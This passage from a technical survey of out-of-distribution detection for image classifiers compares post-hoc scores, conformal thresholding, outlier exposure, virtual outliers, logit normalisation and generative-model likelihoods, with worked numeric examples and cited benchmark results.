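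On a Swin transformer, GEN's average AUROC was 91.5%, compared with 87.6% for MSP. On BiT, a large convolutional network, GEN improved AUROC from 77.0% to 80.0% but worsened FPR95 from 78.7% to 81.0%. The ranking improved on average, but not for the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine the threshold. GEN also cannot separate the two images in the table above because their probabilities are identical.

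### Altering the input before scoring it

ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes both the softmax temperature and the input. Its score is the MSP after temperature scaling, with a divisor $T$ that can be as high as 1,000. For such a large $T$,

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right),$$

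where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average, a gap that ordinary softmax squeezes into the last decimals below 1. The two images in the table have the same gap of 5, so they still tie.

Before taking the final score, ODIN moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

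This step reverses an adversarial perturbation by strengthening the network's current prediction. For small $\varepsilon$, it raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S\|_1$, the step size times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, so inputs with larger gradients gain more. The method works when ID images have larger gradients than OOD images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped ImageNet pictures, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet on the same task, it cut FPR95 from 38.9% to 23.4%.

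ODIN's weak point is the tuning of $T$ and $\varepsilon$, which its developers chose using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this produces a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset, whereas the operator of a real system does not know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive next. It therefore selects $\varepsilon$ without OOD data. The original ODIN paper reports that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but it tested only convolutional networks. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 46.4% for ODIN on a Swin transformer, slightly worse than guessing.

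### Distances to the training features

Distance-based scores look directly for features unlike those of any training image. The Mahalanobis score treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes:

$$s(x) = \max_c\; -(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance scales distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. Suppose a class centre lies at the origin and the two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) scores $-9/4 = -2.25$ and the point (0, 2) scores $-4/0.25 = -16$. The second point is closer to the centre in ordinary distance but much more unusual.

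The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), computes such a score at every layer, perturbs the input much as ODIN does, and combines the layers' scores with a logistic regression fitted on both normal and abnormal inputs. Many later comparisons use only the last layer's features, so they don't need abnormal examples.

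Mahalanobis scores work best on far-OOD inputs. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) calls the scores' performance on near-OOD inputs unsatisfactory, perhaps because the features of such inputs fall inside or near a training class's cluster. Inverting the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ also makes the scores unreliable when some features barely vary or duplicate each other, because small estimation errors then produce very large distances. To prevent this, *COMBOOD* adds a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. As the constant grows, the score approaches a rescaled Euclidean distance.

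Nearest-neighbour scores drop the assumption of Gaussian clouds. The detector stores the features of the training images, scales each feature vector to length 1, and finds the $k$-th closest to the new one:

$$s(x) = -\left\|\frac{h}{\|h\|_2} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\|h_{(k)}\|_2}\right\|_2 .$$

Clusters can then have any shape, and the method needs no class labels. But Rajasekaran and colleagues observe that the scaling discards the length of the feature vector, which can carry information. *COMBOOD* recovers some of this information by adding a Mahalanobis score computed from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. Results also vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar image. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, nearest neighbours on a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 96.1% on textures but only 79.2% on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

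*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) introduces the Vendi Novelty Score, which measures how much a new image would add to the diversity of a class. Each feature vector $h$ again has length 1. For a class with $N_c$ training images, let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $hh^{\top}$ over those images. They sum to 1 and describe how the features are spread across directions. The diversity of the class is $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, the effective number of distinct directions.

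Nine identical feature vectors have one eigenvalue of 1 and a diversity of 1. A tenth identical vector changes nothing. A tenth vector at right angles to the others changes the eigenvalues to 0.9 and 0.1, and diversity rises to $1/(0.81+0.01) \approx 1.22$. The novelty of an input for class $c$, written $\Delta_c(x)$, is the increase in the logarithm of this number. The detector adds up novelty over the $m$ most probable classes:

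$$s(x) = -\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top } m} N_c\, p_c^{\gamma}\, \Delta_c(x).$$

A further term can correct for novelty relative to the whole training set. To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest eigenvalue of each class. Their score had an average FPR95 of 39.0% across three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 45.1% for an improved Mahalanobis score. They tuned the settings on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives.

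### Combining features with logits

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) adds a distance-like term to the energy score. Training features vary mostly within a limited set of directions, which principal component analysis can find. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is its residual, $h^{\perp}$, and the score is

$$s(x) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\,\|h^{\perp}\|_2 .$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts residuals on the same scale as the largest logits of the training images. The term $\alpha\|h^{\perp}\|_2$ then acts as the logit of an extra class, "none of these", and is called the virtual logit. Ranking inputs by the ViM score is equivalent to ranking them by this class's softmax probability. For example, two images with the same logits (8, 1, 0) but virtual logits of 3 and 9 have ViM scores of 5.00 and −1.00, and the extra class gets probabilities of 0.7% and 73%. Energy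 alone would give both images the same score.

ViM helps only if the features of unfamiliar images fall outside the usual directions. Hassan and colleagues report that ViM's FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 14.8% for textures and 83.1% for photographs of places. The features of familiar objects can also fall outside those directions, which may explain why zooming in on an ostrich lowered its ViM ranking so much in the ImageNet-OOD experiments.

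Activation clipping (ReAct) keeps the energy score but caps each feature at a ceiling $c$, so that $\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$, before the final layer computes the logits. The ceiling is usually a high percentile of the training activations. Clipping helps because unfamiliar images sometimes trigger a few features abnormally strongly. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features, which are (2, 2, 2, 2) for a familiar image and (8, 0, 0, 0) for an unfamiliar one. Both logits are 8 without clipping, but a ceiling of 3 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 3 and leaves the familiar image's unchanged.

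Hassan and colleagues found that clipping lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 59.1% to 34.6% on a ResNet-50. But Liu, Lochman and Zach found that clipping raised FPR95 from 79.1% to 96.3% on RepVGG, another convolutional network, so the detector accepted almost every OOD image.

ASH changes the features more drastically by setting most of them to zero. The ASH-S variant then multiplies the remaining features by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ is the sum afterwards. A related method, SCALE, multiplies all the features by a similar factor without pruning any. Pasarkar and Dieng explain that the argument for scaling relies on average activations being higher on ID images, which may not be true in transformers.

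When it does not hold, the ranking can reverse. Hassan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 94.3% for ASH-S on a ResNet-50 but 16.5% on a Swin transformer, where OOD images usually scored higher than ID ones. Architecture only partly explains this. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they found an average FPR95 of 21.7% for SCALE and 58.4% for MSP. Pasarkar and Dieng, using other trained copies of the same architecture and some different test sets, found 71.8% for SCALE and 37.0% for MSP.

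*DAVIS* recovers information that is lost before the score is computed. Many image networks end with a grid of responses for each feature, which they average. Two grids with responses (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average to 1, although the second contains a strong local response. *DAVIS* replaces the average $\mu$ with $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the grid. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the grids give 1 and 1.87. Any feature-based score can use the new values. On a Swin transformer, they lowered the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 69.1% to 37.2%. On a ResNet-50, they lowered that of SCALE only from 24.8% to 22.8%. Near-OOD images remained difficult, and the best FPR95 for them on the Swin transformer was 59.0%.

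### Scores for vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of the class names, so a user can change the classes by editing a list of words. A picture is then OOD if its class is not on the list, rather than if its class is missing from the training data, because the captioned web pictures used for training probably include most everyday objects.

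The basic score, MCM, applies softmax to the cosine similarities $c_k$ between the picture and the class names and takes the largest result, $\max_k e^{c_k/\tau}/\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}$. Like MSP, it depends only on the differences between similarities, so their overall level has no effect. For example, if the only classes are "cat" and "dog" and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, a picture of an aeroplane with similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 has an MCM of 0.88.

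NegLabel and CSP add many words unrelated to the known classes and measure the share of the softmax total that stays with the known ones:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{c_k/\tau} + \sum_{m \in \text{added}} e^{c_m/\tau}} .$$

If one of the added words is "airliner", with a similarity of 0.28, the aeroplane's score falls to 0.003. This returns to the idea of an "other" class but uses words, which are far easier to collect than pictures of everything. The approach can still fail when no added word fits the unfamiliar object, or when one fits a familiar object too well.

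Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DCAC* that average FPR95 on ImageNet was 42.6% for MCM and 17.5% for CSP. *DCAC* lowered CSP's average to 14.3% by learning from the stream of test images. It stores recent images on which the model was uncertain, grouped by predicted class, and reduces the logits of new images that resemble them. The method needs a supply of unfamiliar images that look alike, and an image's score depends on which images came before it.

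### Setting the threshold with ID images

Setting a threshold requires no OOD data. The usual procedure is to score a set of held-out ID images, called calibration images, and pick the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Training images are a poor substitute because the network was fitted to them, so they tend to score higher than new ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of training images would therefore reject more than 5% of new ID images.

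A threshold set from a small calibration set needs a correction. In the first section's invented example, the detector accepted nineteen of twenty ID images with its threshold at the second-lowest score. When a new ID image's score is ranked with those twenty, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places, so it falls below the threshold with probability 2/21. The false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs that the detector flags) is therefore 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

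Conformal p-values build in the correction. With $n$ calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the p-value of a new input is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. If the new input is ID, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, for any scoring function and any finite $n$. With twenty calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags only inputs that score below all twenty, which happens to a new ID image with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. With fewer than nineteen, the smallest possible p-value exceeds 0.05 and the detector never flags anything.

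The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new ID image is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but the assumption fails if the new image comes from a different camera, or if it shows a night scene and the calibration images all show daylight. The false-alarm rate can then exceed $\alpha$ even though every object belongs to a known class. A score that changes as test images arrive, as in *DCAC*, also breaks the assumption unless the calibration accounts for the changes.

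Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points, and with 999 by about 0.7. The 5% is also an average over classes, so a rare class may have many more false alarms than a common one. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the detector catches OOD inputs, so even a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it.

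### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The number of false alarms depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 40%. The detector then flags 555 inputs, of which 495 are false alarms.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 OOD inputs | 60 | 40 |

The detector raises 495 false alarms for 60 catches, so only 11% of flagged inputs are OOD. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would raise 450 false alarms for 600 catches, and 57% of flagged inputs would be OOD. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

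A stricter rule for raising alarms produces fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Suppose a threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs would catch only 30 of the 100 OOD inputs. Compared with the 95% threshold, it would avoid 396 false alarms and miss 30 more OOD inputs, which is worthwhile only if one miss does less harm than about 13 false alarms. The 95% in FPR95 is a reporting convention and isn't based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

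If inputs arrive in batches, an operator can instead limit the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$. It flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values, and under suitable conditions the expected proportion of false alarms among them is at most $q$. With $q = 10\%$, flagging 60 of 10,000 inputs requires their p-values to be at most 0.0006. Conformal p-values can be that small only with at least 1,666 calibration images.

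### Matching the score to the available access

Limited access to the model or its training data rules out many scores, however accurate they are. A commercial service may return only probabilities, and a model's owner may have deleted the training data or be unable to share it.

| Access | Score | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | MSP | No settings to tune |
| Probabilities | GEN | Uses the runner-up classes as well |
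| Logits | Maximum logit | Handles similar classes and multiple labels |
| Logits | Energy | Counts the evidence for every class |
| Network gradients | ODIN | Can improve MSP without training data |
| Features, final layer | ReAct, ASH | Large gains on some convolutional networks |
| Training features and labels | Mahalanobis | Strong on many far-OOD inputs |
| Training features | Nearest neighbours | Allows clusters of any shape |
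| Training features, logits | ViM | Notices features outside the usual directions |
| Some training features and labels, probabilities | Vendi Novelty Score | Needs few training images |
| Vision-language model, class names | MCM, NegLabel, CSP | Needs no training images of the known classes |

GEN depends on very small probabilities, so it loses its advantage if a service rounds them or returns only the top few. ReAct needs training activations once, to set the ceiling at which it clips activations, although Liu, Lochman and Zach also tested a version that sets the ceiling from the current image. The Vendi Novelty Score reached an average AUROC of 89.0% on ImageNet with 1% of the training images and 88.6% with all of them, a difference within the variation between runs.

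Detection scores differ by orders of magnitude in computing time. Pasarkar and Dieng timed a ResNet-50 together with its detector at 0.59 milliseconds per image with GEN, 0.78 with their own score and 64.66 with the improved Mahalanobis score. They state that the computation for the Mahalanobis score grows in proportion to $KD^2$ for $K$ classes and $D$ features. But when all classes share a covariance matrix, transforming the features once by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ reduces the work to about $D^2 + KD$. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, this takes 6 million multiplications instead of 4 billion, so much of the measured delay may be avoidable.

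ODIN needs a backward pass and a second forward pass for each image. Nearest-neighbour search takes both time and memory. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with about 25 megabytes for the Mahalanobis centres and covariance matrix. Pasarkar and Dieng describe the search as a significant burden, while Rajasekaran and colleagues, in *COMBOOD*, describe nearest neighbours as faster than Mahalanobis. Both can be right, because *COMBOOD* measured times on CIFAR, which has 50,000 training images, and compared nearest neighbours with the original multi-layer Mahalanobis method.

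When several scores are practical to compute, they have to be compared on the trained network, because the same formula can help one network and fail on another. MSP is a sensible baseline because it needs no tuning, and any more elaborate score should beat it on that network. Energy and the maximum logit take little compute, so they are reasonable to try next. Feature-based scores are worth their extra requirements when unfamiliar inputs produce confident logits from unusual features. Li and colleagues object that all these scores measure either uncertainty between known classes or distance in feature space, neither of which is the same as whether an input comes from a different distribution.

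## Training with outliers and modelling the input density

A post-hoc score cannot recover details that the classifier learned to discard. Developers can supply the missing information by training the classifier on examples it should reject, or by building a separate model of what the training images look like.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds a second set of images to training, the outliers, which belong to none of the known classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

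$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second is smallest when an outlier's probability is spread evenly over all $K$ classes. With two classes, the second term is 0.69 for an outlier given probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 2.31 for one given 99% and 1%. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images, a value chosen so that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. Kang and colleagues saw networks drift towards the constant guess, which is the same even spread when the classes are equally common. The second term then trains a behaviour that sometimes appears without it.

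Training the toy cat–dog classifier on outliers could teach it to use the third pixel, which it had ignored, only if some of those outliers had that pixel lit.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier for ten epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images from it. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on test sets kept separate from the outliers. For a scene classifier with outliers from the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, the average rose from 66.5% to 90.6%. The training outliers need not resemble the inputs to be detected at test time. A house-number classifier trained with everyday photographs as outliers improved from 96.4% to 99.8% at rejecting icons.

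### An extra class for the outliers

The same outliers can instead train an extra class, "none of these". Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each method would compute with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let $q$ be the probability that an input came from the ID data and not from the outliers, and let $c$ be the largest class probability given that it is ID. Outlier exposure then has an MSP of

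$$q\,c + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

A network with an extra class gives two scores. The first is one minus the extra class's probability, which equals $q$. The second is the largest probability among the known classes, which equals $q\,c$.

These scores can rank the same two pictures differently. Suppose there are two classes. A doubtful picture has $q=0.5$ and $c=0.98$, and an ambiguous picture of a genuine pet has $q=1$ and $c=0.6$. Outlier exposure scores the doubtful picture 0.74 and the pet picture 0.60, so it would reject the pet picture first. The extra-class network scores them 0.50 and 1 by the first rule, and 0.49 and 0.60 by the second, so it would reject the doubtful picture first under either rule.

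Outlier exposure and training with an extra class performed almost equally when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained every method with the same network and schedule. Over five combinations of training data and outliers, mean FPR95 was 60.8% for MSP without outliers, 19.5% for outlier exposure, and 19.3% and 19.6% for the two extra-class scores. Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less competitive, but the later comparison controls the training conditions more tightly. It suggests that the choice between the two methods matters much less than the choice of outliers.

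### How reliance on the chosen outliers shows up

Bitterwolf and colleagues used three very different outlier sets in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives the FPR95 of outlier exposure on four kinds of test image. The rows marked "augmented" are for models trained with stronger random distortions of the training images, so they need their own baseline.

| Outliers in training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Faces |
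|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 62.9% | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| House numbers | 0.0% | 60.6% | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| Tiny Images | 2.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| None, augmented | 47.9% | 60.4% | 17.5% | 76.0% |
| OpenImages, augmented | 9.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

A detector trained with house numbers as outliers detected house numbers almost perfectly but improved little on seven other test sets, where average FPR95 fell only from 66.4% to 63.7%. A detector that used the probability of an extra class trained on house numbers did even worse on uniform noise, accepting all of it as in-distribution.

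Even training with varied photographs left a gap on near-OOD images. OpenImages, a large set of web photographs, barely helped with CIFAR-100, while Tiny Images more than halved the error, partly because the CIFAR images were taken from Tiny Images. When the extra class's probability was the only score, a network trained with OpenImages had an FPR95 of 0.05% on unseen OpenImages pictures but 72.0% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than using no outliers at all. The same network's largest known-class probability gave an FPR95 of 55.2% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend using the largest known-class probability when nobody knows what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

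Outliers can also be too easy to distinguish from the training images. If they were resized with a different interpolation method, the network can separate the two sets perfectly by the resizing artefacts and learn nothing about their content. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they made outliers by adding noise to training images, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. They also found that variety mattered more than quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 to 30 outlier classes raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 78.5% to 85.1%, and going from 30 to 50 added only 0.2 points. Using just 50,000 images from Tiny Images barely reduced detection performance.

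New work can no longer use Tiny Images, because its creators withdrew it over offensive content. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in their *outlier exposure* code repository. They removed images that belong to the classes of CIFAR or of Places and LSUN, two scene datasets often used as test sets.

Outliers can also be made from the training images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) cut training images into small blocks and shuffled them until no class was recognisable. Adding these images to Tiny Images lowered the FPR95 of their method, which gives outliers an extra label, from 44.5% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100. Such a large gain means that the original outliers, though varied, were missing useful examples. Li and colleagues warn that outlier exposure can also do harm. Another variant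 perturbs the outliers adversarially and is meant for detectors that must withstand attack.

### Virtual outliers

Virtual outlier synthesis (*VOS*; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers in feature space, so none need to be collected. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features, with a shared covariance matrix as in the Mahalanobis score, and updates the fit as training changes the features. It then draws 10,000 feature vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier $v$.

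The final layer turns $v$ into logits and hence into an energy score. A small additional network converts energy into $g$, an estimated probability that the input is ID. Training adds the following to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log g(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log(1-g(v))\big].$$

The first part pushes $g$ towards 1 for training images, and the second pushes it towards 0 for virtual outliers. At test time, $g$ is the detection score.

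Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. For a detector with 20 known classes, AUROC on unfamiliar objects was 83.7% with the energy score after ordinary training, 88.7% with VOS and 90.2% with outlier exposure on real photographs. Virtual outliers achieved about three-quarters of the gain from real ones. Gaussian noise in feature space, a much cruder substitute, reached 86.0%. Training the virtual outliers as an extra class was much worse than using the loss above, with an FPR95 of 65.3% compared with 47.5%. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% relative to the energy score, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7%.

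Virtual outliers enter the network after its feature layers. They can tighten the boundary around the known classes, but they contain no pixels, so they cannot expose the feature layers to visual details that those layers discard.

### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation (LogitNorm) uses no outliers of any kind. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, start from a side effect of the ordinary loss. Once the network classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by lengthening the logit vector $z$. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the answer. LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their own length during training:

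$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|_2)}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|_2)}}.$$

Both vectors now have the same loss, so only a change of direction can reduce it. The constant $\tau$, which is 0.04 for CIFAR-10, sets the maximum confidence of the normalised output.

At test time the detector applies the ordinary MSP to unnormalised logits, so their length affects the score. With house numbers as the OOD set, the average length was 12.8 for ID images and 10.9 for OOD images after ordinary training, and 1.48 and 0.49 after LogitNorm. The ratio of ID to OOD length therefore rose from about 1.2 to about 3. This increase was observed in experiments, but the loss does not constrain length, so it is not guaranteed on a new dataset.

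Averaged over six test sets, LogitNorm cut the FPR95 of MSP from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100, with nearly unchanged accuracy. On scenes, the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. LogitNorm also makes the raw probabilities far too low to read as probabilities of being correct. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3.2 to 67.0 percentage points, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.4.

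### Likelihoods from generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the images. It assigns each image a density $p(x)$, also called its likelihood, and the obvious detector rejects images with low likelihood. This approach needs no class labels or outliers.

A flow is a generative model built from an invertible network $f$, which turns an image into a list of numbers $u=f(x)$ of the same length. Training makes these numbers look like draws from a standard Gaussian $p_u$, and the likelihood is exact:

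$$\log p(x) = \log p_u(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for stretching. If $f(x)=2x$ in one dimension, $f$ spreads the data out by a factor of two, so the density of $x$ is twice that of $u$. A variational autoencoder instead compresses the image into a short code and decodes it, and we can only approximate its likelihood. Researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

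In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10. The model used 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A Glow trained on clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits. Autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time, had the same problem, and averaging five flows did not help. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. In the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, the likelihood from a later PixelCNN version had an AUROC of 15.8% on house numbers, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

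### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to variance. Under a standard normal distribution, data with mean 0 and variance $v$ have an average log-density of $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac{v}{2}$, so a set with variance below 1 scores higher than the data the distribution was fitted to. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in every colour channel. For flows whose volume-change term is the same for all images, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will score higher than CIFAR-10 whatever the trained weights are. Fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, as the calculation implies.

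The typical-set explanation extends this to many dimensions. A draw from a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates almost always lies about 55 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that almost no draws land there. A point can thus have high density without looking like a sample. A typicality test therefore flags images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that such a test still reduces an image to one number, and that very different distributions can produce the same spread of that number.

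Image complexity is a more concrete explanation. $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the length in bits of the file that an ideal compressor based on the model would produce, and plain images compress well under almost any scheme. Images of a constant colour needed just 0.589 bits per dimension in the CIFAR-10 flow. On this view, likelihood mostly measures simplicity, and a detector should subtract a general-purpose compressor's file size from $-\log_2 p(x)$.

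The misestimation account attributes the high density of house numbers to an error in the model. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs never produces house numbers, its density there is zero and the flow is wrong. Ordinary training does little to correct this error, because a model that moved 1% of its total probability to house numbers would lengthen the code for each CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.015 bits, out of about 10,600. The disagreement with the typical-set account depends on whether the true distribution never produces house numbers or only produces them very rarely. If they are very rare, a high density could be correct, because they might occupy a tiny region.

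Better density estimates might not be enough to detect out-of-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by their exact density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates training images from uniform noise. Such a classifier may not distinguish a horse from a house number, since neither looks like noise.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a second, background model instead of with uniform noise. The detector scores each image by $\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, which cancels the factors that make an image likely under both models. Suppose a photograph needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the main model and 3.9 under the background model, while a house number needs 2.4 and 2.5. The photograph then scores 0.4 bits per dimension and the house number 0.1, so the ratio correctly ranks the photograph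 higher.

The method described by Bitterwolf and colleagues trains the background model on perturbed copies of the training images. They showed that an ideal ratio gives the same ranking as a classifier trained to separate the originals from the copies, and that the classifier is simpler to train. Using the ratio to repair a density model therefore brings back the dependence on chosen outliers. In their experiments, ratios and such classifiers both did poorly compared with methods that also used class labels. Outlier exposure can repair a density model more directly, by penalising it unless outliers have clearly lower likelihoods than training images. Hendrycks and colleagues used this approach to raise AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%, though it reached only 68.5% on CIFAR-100.

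### Diffusion models as detectors

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths, which also makes it useful for cleaning images before classification. To use one as a detector, a developer trains it only on ID images, adds noise to a new image, and measures how well the model restores it. Faint noise leaves enough of the picture for the model to restore almost any image, while heavy noise erases so much that the model fills in content from its training data.

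Jaziri and colleagues record the whole denoising trajectory. At each noise level, their detector, DISC, compares the noisy image with its denoised version using measures that include pixel error, perceptual similarity, local structure, texture and frequency content. They then fit an isolation forest to the ID trajectories, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

On ImageNet, DISC averaged 74.0% AUROC, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based score. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 82.6%, below the 84.2% of the plain Mahalanobis score but above the 75.3% of a diffusion model that used pixel error alone. The test sets included mirrored, partly blacked-out and corrupted images of known classes, which most benchmarks would count as ID. Classifiers are trained to ignore many such changes, so the ImageNet result is better evidence that DISC detects altered images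 than that it detects new classes.

DISC can also indicate what kind of shift has occurred. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind identified the kind correctly for 62.0% of ImageNet inputs when given DISC's measurements, and for 33.7% when given all the classifier-based scores together. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 71.3% and 70.8%. DISC has to denoise every input repeatedly, and Jaziri and colleagues compare the computation this takes to that of running an ensemble of networks.

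### When each route is worth its cost

Training with outliers does not always beat a good post-hoc score. Ma and colleagues compared average FPR95 for several methods on the same networks:

| Method | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, transformer | ImageNet, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.6% | 80.6% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| LogitNorm | 72.4% | 56.1% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
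| ViM | 28.7% | 51.5% | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 64.9% | 57.6% | 14.6% | 23.0% |

Outlier exposure was the best of these four on both transformers, but on the DenseNet its error was more than twice that of ViM, which needs no retraining. A developer who has the training features should therefore try ViM before collecting outliers. LogitNorm adds almost no computation, so it is worth testing whenever a network is due for retraining. If anyone will use the network's probabilities, the developer should also fit a temperature after training.

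Outlier exposure is worth using when varied outliers are easy to obtain and someone can check that they contain none of the known classes. Holding back whole kinds of unfamiliar image for testing, and repeating the training with a second outlier source, shows how much the detector relies on the outliers it was trained with. If the error is near zero on images like those outliers and unchanged on the rest, the detector has learned to recognise that source. VOS suits object detection, where a single photograph can mix known and unknown objects and clean outliers are hard to obtain.

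Raw likelihood is a poor choice for photographs even when labels are unavailable. A diffusion detector is a better label-free option if the application allows time for many denoising steps, particularly if a change in appearance alone is a reason to stop classifying, as with scans from an unfamiliar machine.

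## Testing a detector and reading benchmark scores

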